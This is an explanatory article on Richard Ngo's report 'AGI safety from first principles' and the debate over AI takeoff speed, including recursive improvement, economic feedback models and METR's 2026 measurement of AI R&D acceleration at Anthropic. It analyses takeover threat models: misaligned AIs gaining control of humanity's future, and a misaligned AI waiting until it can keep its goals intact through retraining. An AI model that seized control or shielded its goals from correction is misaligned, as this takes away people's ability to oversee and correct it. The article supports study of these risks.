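# Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" and its expectations about takeoff speed

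## What the report argues and how it defines its terms

*AGI safety from first principles* is a report by the AI researcher Richard Ngo on why advanced AI might permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Ngo published it on 28 September 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The report has six parts and about 15,000 words. Only a small share of it concerns "takeoff", the transition from AI that matches people to AI that far outdoes them. It discusses how that transition might happen, how long it might take, and whether people could stay in control during it.

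### Ngo and the arguments he inherited

Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and machine learning at Cambridge, then worked as a research engineer on the AGI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in 2022. By the time he finished *AGI safety from first principles*, he had left full-time technical work for a PhD at Cambridge on how far the development of AI resembles the evolution of human intelligence. He wrote in the report's conclusion that he made the change because he now thought analysing the field's core ideas was more valuable, and more neglected, than technical safety research. He gave up the PhD in 2021 to work on AI governance at OpenAI. He has since resigned and works independently, according to the podcast Manifold.

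Ngo told 80,000 Hours that when he entered AI safety, he found much less clarity about what the problem was than he had expected. In the introduction to *AGI safety from first principles*, he complained that early work had lost some of its relevance now that machine learning dominated AI, and that the newer work was "scattered and brief".

Ngo had already tried to sort the arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). He listed six, each of which a person could accept while rejecting the others. The oldest came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who founded the field. They argued that a superintelligent AI would maximise some goal, that nobody can write down a goal that captures human values, and that the AI would seize control to pursue whatever goal it had. People would have no chance to notice and fix the mistake, because an AI that had passed human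 level would increase its own intelligence very quickly. The argument depends on this speed, since a slower increase would give people time to make corrections. A summary of a separate essay, *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, similarly describes the early case as a failure of alignment combined with a sharp jump in capability.

Other items on Ngo's list don't require such a jump. In the one he took from the researcher Paul Christiano, AIs become the world's dominant economic actors, any company or country that slows down to make its AI safer falls behind its competitors, and people eventually lose the ability to understand or correct the AIs' decisions.

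Ngo was uneasy about this abundance of arguments. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, that is a warning sign of motivated thinking. He also gave a counterexample. Somebody worrying about nuclear weapons in the 1930s could have feared deliberate use, accidents, a runaway chain reaction or political instability, and the overall worry would have been sound. A commenter on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, who had taken part in the early debates, thought the criticism was unfair to the founders, who had already worried about a world of many competing AIs. Ngo replied that he meant the field as a whole. He had noticed researchers talking less about recursive self-improvement (an AI rewriting its own code) and more about what happens as hardware scales up, and he thought a larger share of them now expected a slow takeoff. He added that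 he was a newcomer and might be wrong about this.

Ngo later added a note to the post saying that his views had changed. He now saw four of the entries, including the Yudkowsky–Bostrom argument and Christiano's, as aspects of a single argument, and he wrote the 2020 report to explain it.

### The second species argument

Human beings control the planet because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually do better at the tasks through which people hold that control. If the AIs do not want to obey, humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the second species argument, and notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has a similar idea under the name "gorilla problem". He found the argument plausible but thought it rested on vague concepts, so he broke it into four claims. Without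 a concerted effort at prevention, he wrote, there is a significant chance that:

1. people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
2. those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
3. those goals will conflict with what people want;
4. the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

"AGI safety from first principles" has a short introduction, four parts that each cover one premise, and a short conclusion. The four parts are on superintelligence, goals and agency, alignment, and control.

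Ngo does not take the second premise for granted. He breaks agency into six abilities: awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, caring about distant and long-term effects, internal coherence, and flexibility. He can imagine a language model that has none of these abilities but answers questions no human can. But he also argues that training in open-ended environments rewards planning, and that developers will want agents because they are more useful. Goals that an AI learns in small training environments may also grow in scope. Similarly, humans evolved in small groups, and some now try to influence the world centuries ahead.

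Ngo supports the third premise by arguing that human desires are complex and nuanced, and that existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

Speed matters to the fourth premise. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo writes that misaligned AGIs would gain control through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination. He says this depends on the speed of AI development, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them in use, and how well people cooperate politically and economically. The first premise requires only that somebody builds superintelligence, whether that takes a month or forty years, and the second and third concern what the AIs are like. Speed was essential to the founders' argument, but in Ngo's it is one of four conditions on the last premise.

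Ngo also ranked his confidence. He was surest of the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least sure of the second, each time assuming that the earlier premises hold. The chance that the whole argument is right is then a product:

$$P(\text{all four}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times P(4\mid 1,2,3)$$

Ngo did not assign numbers to the factors. If each of the four were 0.8, their product would be about 0.41. Someone who became certain of a very short takeoff might raise the last factor to nearly 1, but the product would still be only about 0.51. Ngo's ranking means that he was more confident that hostile superintelligent agents would win than that AIs would become such agents at all.

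Ngo conceded that his arguments about goals might rely too heavily on comparisons with people, but he did not see how anyone could reason about generally intelligent systems without them. In a follow-up report, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, he grouped his 2020 work with earlier presentations that had framed the case for misaligned goals mainly in terms of "abstract principles".

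### Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

Ngo starts from a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, which he paraphrases as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He then separates understanding how to do a task from being motivated to do it, and uses "intelligence" only for the understanding. This lets him treat the first premise separately from the second, since a system could be extremely intelligent in this sense without having any motivation.

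A reader of *AGI safety from first principles* pointed out that Legg's own wording refers to goals rather than tasks: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The difference seems to affect how we would judge a child who solves pattern puzzles without caring about them. Ngo answered that the environment in Legg's formal setting already includes the goal, in the form of a reward, so "task" is a fair translation. But he agreed that a definition based on what goes on inside a mind, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful than one based on results, though nobody in the exchange offered such a definition.

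Ngo defines an AGI as an AI that generalises well enough to reach human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, including abstract ones with little training data, such as running a company. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he called this definition "not very precise" and said people have a rough idea of general intelligence without understanding how it works. He still thought it reasonable to speak of more and less intelligence, just as it makes sense to say that some machines are bigger than people even though size also has several dimensions (height, width, weight). He hoped for a better theory later, as happened with energy, which people harnessed in the industrial revolution before they had a precise concept of it.

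Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Ngo makes "greatly exceeds" concrete: a superintelligence does better than all of humanity could if people coordinated globally and had no help from other advanced AI. This bar is so high that an AI that outperformed every individual scientist in that scientist's own field might still not meet it. The definition matters when comparing forecasts, because a writer with a lower bar will report less time between AGI and superintelligence even if they expect the same events.

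### Two ways of building capable AI

Ngo explains "generalises" in the definition of AGI by contrasting two approaches to building AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. Ngo compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still had to adapt to each use. His AI examples are the agents of the time that played StarCraft, Dota and Go, which performed well only on games they had practised extensively. In the generalisation-based approach, a system takes on new tasks with little or no specific training by reusing what it learned elsewhere. His examples are OpenAI's language models. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word of a text and then set records on several other language tasks without further training on them, and GPT-3 went further.

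Humans are his other example. Evolution and childhood give people skills such as fast learning, language and abstraction, almost entirely through activities that have little to do with their adult jobs.

Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. For example, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and then faced humans, who play in a different style. One can count self-play and play against humans as a single task, or as two tasks with some generalisation between them.

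Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful. He was confident that it would be the first approach to produce superhuman self-driving cars, and he thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He used the job of chief executive as an example of where the approach would fall short. Setting a strategy, choosing whom to hire and writing a speech all depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors, its government, and how each of these will change over decades. Developers cannot simulate all of that, and an AI cannot learn it from real examples, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) often needs billions of steps even for much simpler problems, and the world has few chief executives. Ngo's alternative is to train an AI on other tasks that are rich in data, such as following instructions in a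 simulated world, and have it apply the resulting skills to the job.

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that task-based systems would scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. Ngo was sceptical. He wrote that a herculean effort, with help from other task-based AIs, might achieve this, but he expected AIs that generalise to get there well before. The disagreement matters for takeoff because, if Drexler is right, AI passes people in one field after another, and there may be no clear moment when human-level AGI arrives from which to measure takeoff speed.

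### Why AI could far exceed people

Ngo considers it hard to deny that a superintelligent AI is possible in principle, and he gives three reasons. First, transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons do. If thought sped up by the same factor, an AI could do more than seven years of human thinking in one minute. Faster signals may not speed up thought by that much, but Ngo needs only a fraction of the gain for his argument. Second, he sees nothing to stop a neural network from being several orders of magnitude larger than a human brain. Third, evolution has had little time to select for skills that matter in modern life, such as mathematical reasoning, which suggests that easy improvements remain.

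Ngo also considers the objection that AI may be unable to reach human level, because general intelligence may have required something specific to the human past, such as a social "arms race" among our ancestors. He answers that developers could recreate most such conditions in artificial training environments. Quantum effects in neurons would be much harder to copy, but he thinks the brain is too messy for intelligence to depend on them.

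In the AXRP interview, Ngo illustrated what this might amount to by imagining 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, with their thinking and their computers sped up a thousandfold. They could do five centuries of work in six months, though Ngo acknowledged that they would be at a disadvantage in dealing with the outside world, which would not speed up with them. His three reasons show that abilities far above the human level are possible, but not how quickly AI would reach them.

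### Takeoff

Ngo calls the time between human-level AGI and superintelligence the takeoff period. If a laboratory built the first human-level AGI in 2040 and a superintelligence existed by 2050, the takeoff period would be ten years.

In a fast takeoff, this period lasts weeks or months, as it would if AGI arrived in January and superintelligence by April. In a slow takeoff, it lasts years or decades, as in the ten-year case. A discontinuous takeoff is a sudden jump in capability that comes before AI has had transformative effects on the world. This would happen if a laboratory whose systems had barely affected the economy found one new idea and trained a model that outperformed all of humanity. A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous, though people often confuse the two. For example, AI just short of human level might transform the economy over a decade, and getting from there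 to superintelligence might then take three months.

Takeoff speed is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Someone could expect AGI in 2100, for example, and still expect takeoff to last only a week. Ngo sets the date aside, noting only that many researchers expected AGI within the century and that the rest of his report does not depend on the question. Asked for a date on the AXRP podcast in 2022, he said he had no strong views and largely deferred to a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median he remembered as around 2045 or 2050.

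Ngo does not focus on how long takeoff would last. He notes that there are significant disagreements about this and discusses them briefly in the section on control. He says more about what would drive takeoff. To the usual sources of progress, which are more computing power, better algorithms and better data, he adds three that become more important as AIs grow more capable: copying an AGI many times, AGIs learning from one another, and recursive improvement, in which AI systems advance the research that produces their successors.

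## How AI would improve its successors, and what has been measured

Ngo described copying, AIs learning from each other, and recursive improvement, but didn't quantify any of them. By late 2026 AI companies were handing much of their research to AIs, and outsiders had begun to estimate how much this sped up the companies' work.

### Copying and learning from other AIs

Training an AI costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one AGI can afford to run many copies, each with all the skills and knowledge of the original. Ngo noted that in 2020 copying an AI let people use it on many tasks at once but did not widen the range of tasks it could do. He expected this to change once AIs could break a hard problem into parts, as people do, because a group of copies could then finish work that no single copy could. Following Bostrom, he called such a group a collective AGI, and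 he thought we should expect superintelligence to be deployed in this form.

Large groups can waste effort through poor coordination, but Ngo argues that coordination depends on skills such as language and understanding what others think, and that AIs should eventually surpass people at these too. He puts particular weight on cultural learning, in which an AI acquires knowledge from others and passes on its own discoveries. This ability made possible the rise of human civilisation over the last ten thousand years. Ngo sees little reason to think people have reached its limit, and an AGI's advantage over a person in cultural learning might be much larger than a person's over a chimpanzee.

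Forecasters now use the copying argument to estimate how large a future research workforce could be. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy institute GovAI, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

### AIs doing AI research

Earlier writers mostly pictured recursive improvement as a single AI rewriting its own source code. Ngo gave three reasons to think instead about AIs doing AI research. First, AIs are easy to copy, so improving "itself" is not meaningfully different for an AI from building a similar successor. Second, modern AIs are neural networks, which get nearly all their intelligence from training. Changing the numbers inside a network directly would be like trying to make a person cleverer through brain surgery, so an AI would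 more likely redesign its architecture or training process and then train again. Third, Ngo saw no use in requiring that humans play no part, so he counts the process as recursive improvement if AIs do nearly all the intellectual work.

One reader doubted the comparison with surgery because an AI, unlike a surgeon, has exact access to every connection in its own network. But the reader agreed that self-improvement would probably happen through retraining.

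The older phrase "recursive self-improvement" is still used, but with several meanings. In a 2026 research note for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham observe that some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI progress. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for progress that needs no people. A company could therefore truthfully announce recursive self-improvement in the weakest sense while still being far from the strongest.

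Ngo drew two consequences from his reframing, the first being that a lack of computing power may slow the process. An AI might design a better algorithm in an afternoon and then have to wait months for its successor to be trained. Experiments use even more computing power than final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

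How much this matters depends on whether clever thinking can replace experiments. If it can, a million AI researchers could make good progress with today's chips, but if every idea needs a large test, most of them would be waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour and computing power could replace each other in one version of their model, but not in the version that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. The data are therefore consistent with either a severe bottleneck or a mild one.

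A second consequence, according to Ngo, is that an AI that wants to keep its goals has to be sure that retraining will not change them. That requires solving many of the problems that AI safety researchers are working on. Ngo thought this should make us more optimistic that people would solve them before a misaligned AI started improving itself.

A reader replied that needing a solution does not make one easier to find. An AI might want a time machine, for example, but that would not make one easier to build. And if the AI is powerful enough to solve any problem it wants to, its success is weak evidence that people could do the same. The reader is right about the difficulty, but part of Ngo's point still holds. A misaligned AI that cannot protect its goals has a reason to wait, which gives people time. Another reader pointed out that an AI might not care whether retraining changes its goals,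 or might be no better than people at telling whether it had preserved them. In either case, the AI would have no reason to wait.

### Does each gain produce a larger one?

Once AIs do most AI research, the rate of progress depends on how much greater intelligence improves their research. Ngo asked whether increasing an AI's intelligence by some amount δ would increase the intelligence of the best successor it can build by more or less than δ. If by more, he wrote, recursive improvement will eventually speed up AI research dramatically.

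Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI gains 10 points of intelligence, and each later gain is half the one before it. The total then approaches 20 points and never passes it:

$$10+5+2.5+1.25+\dots = \frac{10}{1-0.5}=20$$

If each gain is instead 1.5 times the one before, the first five are 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8 and 50.6 points, for a total of about 132.

The ratio alone does not determine the speed, because generations can take different amounts of time. If every gain is 10 points, a ratio of one, but the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. If the ratio is 1.5 but each generation takes twice as long as the one before, progress slows down even though every gain is larger than the last. The first year brings 10 points, the next two years bring 7.5 points a year, and the four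 after that bring about 5.6 a year.

Intelligence also has no agreed unit, and the choice of unit can change whether gains appear to shrink or grow. If three successive models score 100, 110 and 115 on a test, the gains are 10 and 5, and the ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.5. But if every 5 points doubles the length of task a model can complete, the same three models could manage tasks of one, four and eight hours. Measured in hours, the gains are 3 and 4, and the ratio is about 1.3.

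Yudkowsky had argued from human evolution that the returns are high. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the ape-like *Australopithecus*, so large gains in thinking ability did not require exponentially more evolution. People then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its inventions to improve its own thinking, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to be far steeper than ours.

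The researcher Max Daniel objected that ideas are getting harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. If AI research works the same way, each generation of AIs faces harder problems than the last, and its greater intelligence may only keep progress from slowing. This evidence does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, which was about better brains, because those industries added researchers with ordinary human brains. But it does mean that progress will speed up only if the gain from better brains outweighs the growing difficulty.

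Ngo drew a more limited conclusion from the evolutionary argument than Yudkowsky did. He thought it gave strong reason to expect progress to eventually become much faster than it was in 2020, but he was much less confident about when. The feedback from AIs improving their successors might make little difference until AIs were already superintelligent, in which case the takeoff period itself would still be slow.

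### An economic version of the test

Cunningham and colleagues ask almost the same question as Ngo, but in terms of quantities that a company could measure. Their central variable is algorithmic efficiency, $A$. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computing power, $A$ doubles. The speed at which it improves is $\dot{A}$, and $C$ stands for what AI can do. Progress keeps accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power if

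$$\underbrace{\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}_{\text{building on earlier ideas}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{AI helping with research}}>1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1%. Daniel's objection is, in effect, that the first term is well below one, and Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms support this. The second term is what Ngo calls recursive improvement, in which better algorithms make AIs more capable and more capable AIs find better algorithms. The question is whether this effect is strong enough to bring the sum of the two terms up to one. If the sum is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is lower, the growth rate falls over time.

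This version avoids both problems with Ngo's test. It uses rates of progress, so it accounts for how long each generation lasts. The choice of unit for capability cancels out, because capability appears once as a result of better algorithms and once as a cause of them.

Cunningham and colleagues then put in rough numbers, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They set the return on research at one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From the historical relation between computing power and index scores, they estimate the strength of the link from algorithms to capability at about 6.5. Acceleration would then sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

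One estimate of how close AI has come compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop's strength is about 0.56, a little over half of what it needs.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would mean the loop is even weaker. They also think the loop is getting stronger, because newer models help researchers much more than early ones did. An average over a year or more can hide a recent rise. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

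### How much AI research AIs now do

According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AIs were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months, but did not give the starting share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of development to AIs, but adds that no AI can yet design and build its own successor unaided.

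These figures measure how much work AIs do, and it is hard to infer the speed of progress from them. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that a growing role for AI in research does not demonstrate a sustained loop, which requires each round of improvement to increase the capacity for the next.

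METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct outside evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the study's design. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

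METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

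When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. In the first case, part of the measured acceleration would be an error.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

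METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions of AI and other factors simply add together, a pace that doubled with AI's help would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

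The 80% figure is much harder to check than the benchmark trend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this removed confidential information that could help other developers. METR saw all of that evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for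 automated research.

### Why a doubled pace does not settle the test

A doubled pace does not by itself show that Ngo's ratio is above one. In the invented example from earlier, each gain is half the last. If progress had been running at 10 points a year, and AI now let developers finish a generation every three months, the first year would bring gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, or 18.75 in all, which is nearly twice the old pace. The second year would bring only about 1.2. Anyone measuring during the first year would see a large acceleration, even though progress was about to slow almost to a stop.

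METR also did not observe Anthropic with its other resources held constant, as the economic test requires. Computing power and staff at the leading companies have been growing several-fold a year, so part of the underlying progress came from that growth, even if AI caused most of the speed-up.

AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". For example, if the software that runs a chip is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can double its efficiency once and then improve it no further. Other parts of the work, such as finding new architectures, take more resources to check and may improve more slowly, eventually limiting overall progress. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where such a spurt would show up most clearly.

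The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is far too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. His estimate of the loop's strength is much lower than the one above. In the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, it would mean that those 16 points on the index had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a factor of four.

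Naam also argued that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. He published in September, before METR's study. The study's figure of 1.9 weakens this part of his case but does not refute his central claim, because the pace of progress can double without runaway acceleration. Naam says that better data might change the picture and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

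A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still greatly speed up AI progress. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model in which the feedback has a strength of 0.7, below the threshold of one for runaway progress. In that model, if AIs took over all AI research, the first year would bring 3.5 years of progress at the old rate, without additional computing power.

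## How long the passage to superintelligence would take

### Evidence for a short takeoff

Ngo's evidence that takeoff could be short came partly from game-playing programs. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later. OpenAI Five lost to professional Dota teams in August 2018 and beat the reigning world champions the following April. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo observed that these two programs and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, all took a long time to develop but then moved quickly from strong amateur to superhuman play.

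AI's record in games suggests that an AI may cross the whole range of human skill quickly. But a program can practise a game by playing itself millions of times, and nobody can practise running a company that way. The gap to superintelligence is also larger, since Ngo defines it as outdoing all of humanity working together, while a game champion is only somewhat better than a strong amateur.

Ngo also cited human evolution as evidence. Our ancestors became far more intelligent than chimpanzees in only a few million years, partly because their brains grew, and he expected adding hardware to an AI to be much easier than evolving a larger brain.

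In a September 2021 document, Ngo gave an account of human evolution that weakens this evidence. He argued that chimpanzees already have a good deal of general intelligence, but that evolution never selected them for skills such as developing technology, because they had no culture that accumulated knowledge. Once humans had such a culture, those skills became useful and evolution selected for them strongly. AIs learn from human language and culture from the start, so they already have this gain and cannot get it again later.

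In a comment on the document, the researcher Carl Shulman said that other sudden gains might remain. One would come from making fewer mistakes in long chains of reasoning, where a small improvement in each step can make a large difference to what an AI can finish. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but at 99.9% per step that rises to about 90%.

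### Arguments against a sudden jump

Ngo reported three arguments against the most extreme scenario, in which AI leaps ahead before it has had transformative effects. Many developers will compete to build general abilities into their AIs, so none is likely to find a large, easy improvement that all the others missed. Computing power, which some researchers consider the main driver of progress, grows fairly steadily. And technologies have improved gradually much more often than in jumps.

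The last argument has a long history in this debate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would develop like farming or industry, with each invention making the next ones possible over decades or centuries. Some technologies are exceptions to this gradual pattern, such as the first nuclear bombs, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

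In a dispute over the argument from competition, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that competition makes progress gradual, while Max Daniel was more persuaded. Competition does make progress more gradual when it consists of many small improvements, because a hundred teams will find the easy ones early. It helps less if one missing idea matters a great deal, since all the teams can overlook it and whoever finds it first will jump ahead until the others catch up.

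Deep learning surprised people on both sides of the debate over takeoff speed. When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he had focused on recursive self-improvement when answering Hanson and had missed the more mundane possibility that AI would improve rapidly once people used far more computing power. He still expected self-improvement to take over once AI was capable enough. Ngo thought the episode should make everyone less confident in any single abstract account of how AI will develop.

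As Ngo pointed out, none of the three arguments rules out a takeoff that is fast but continuous.

### Ngo's conclusion and the exchange with MacAskill

Ngo was confident in 2020 that AI progress would eventually become much faster, but he did not predict a fast takeoff, because the speed-up might come only after AGIs were already superintelligent.

Ngo was a little more specific in an exchange with the philosopher Will MacAskill, where he called a takeoff of under a decade "fairly plausible". That is weaker than "likely", and "under a decade" includes both a takeoff of nine years, which is slow by his definition, and one of nine weeks. They discussed speed in terms of how long the economy takes to double. Ngo also thought the case for worrying about AI should not depend on extreme speed.

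The best-known economic definition comes from Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year:

$$2^{1/4}-1\approx 0.19$$

Christiano expected a slow takeoff in this sense. He thought AI powerful enough to transform the economy would come before far more powerful AI, and that the gap would probably last years.

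Christiano's and Ngo's definitions can classify the same takeoff differently. If world output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and again in 2035, Christiano would call the takeoff slow. Ngo would call it fast if human-level AGI arrived in January 2035 and superintelligence in April. The word "slow" can also mislead in ordinary conversation, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown.

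MacAskill later co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) with Fin Moorhouse. They argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, the world should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade. They think this would happen even if AIs did not speed up their own development, computing power stopped growing, and algorithms improved more slowly than before.

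### When does takeoff begin?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, objected that there may be no distinct takeoff period to measure. If AI surpasses people at one task decades before another, human-level AGI has no clear arrival date. By the time an AI matches people at everything, it may be far better than them at most things.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes a similar prediction. Many companies in many countries are improving and deploying AI at once, and its abilities form a "jagged frontier", far ahead of people's at some tasks and behind at others. People may recognise AGI only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions.

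By late 2026 AI abilities were extremely uneven. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. That month Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Most of the errors came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

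The exam probably overstates how often AI fails at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built its questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The contrast with the proofs still supports Garfinkel. A mathematician could reasonably say that AI passed the human level some time ago, while someone who needs a machine to read a diagram correctly every time could say that it has not. If superintelligence arrived in 2031, the mathematician might report a takeoff of five years and the other person a takeoff of one year.

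The objection is weaker if we measure the time from a more specific starting point. AI research is the most important ability for the speed of AI progress, and an AI could take over nearly all of that work while still being poor at reading diagrams.

### How Ngo's view changed

Ngo's 2021 debate with Yudkowsky was mostly about how hard it is to align AI, but near the end Ngo said that their disagreement depended "to a surprising extent" on takeoff speed. He then asked Yudkowsky to write a response to Christiano's essay.

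Yudkowsky did not expect the world to spend long with AI that was powerful enough to transform the economy but not powerful enough to end the world. He said he would be very pleasantly surprised if people used such systems widely for five years. Ngo asked how governments might behave after "a century's worth of changes within a decade", with people ten times richer. Nate Soares, who moderated, took this to be roughly what Ngo expected, though Ngo had posed it only as a hypothetical.

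Much of Ngo's hope depended on that intermediate period, when people could study fairly capable AIs and learn how to align more powerful ones. In his document later that month, Ngo noted that programs had beaten people at chess, Go and StarCraft without being nearly as general as people had once thought necessary. He expected this pattern to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

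This was a change from 2020, when he said he would be surprised to see language models that were good at code and mathematics before an agentic AGI, meaning a general AI that pursues goals. The later view has been more accurate. OpenAI's Codex was writing short programs in 2021, when language models could barely act on their own. The models of late 2026 do act as agents, often for hours, so one could argue that skill and agency eventually arrived together. But they still fall short of Ngo's definition of AGI, which includes doing jobs such as running a company.

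An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not settle Ngo's argument with Yudkowsky, who had commented on the same document that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving it before the world ends. Yudkowsky thought that designing molecular machines was a different order of problem, and that an AI able to do that would already be extremely dangerous.

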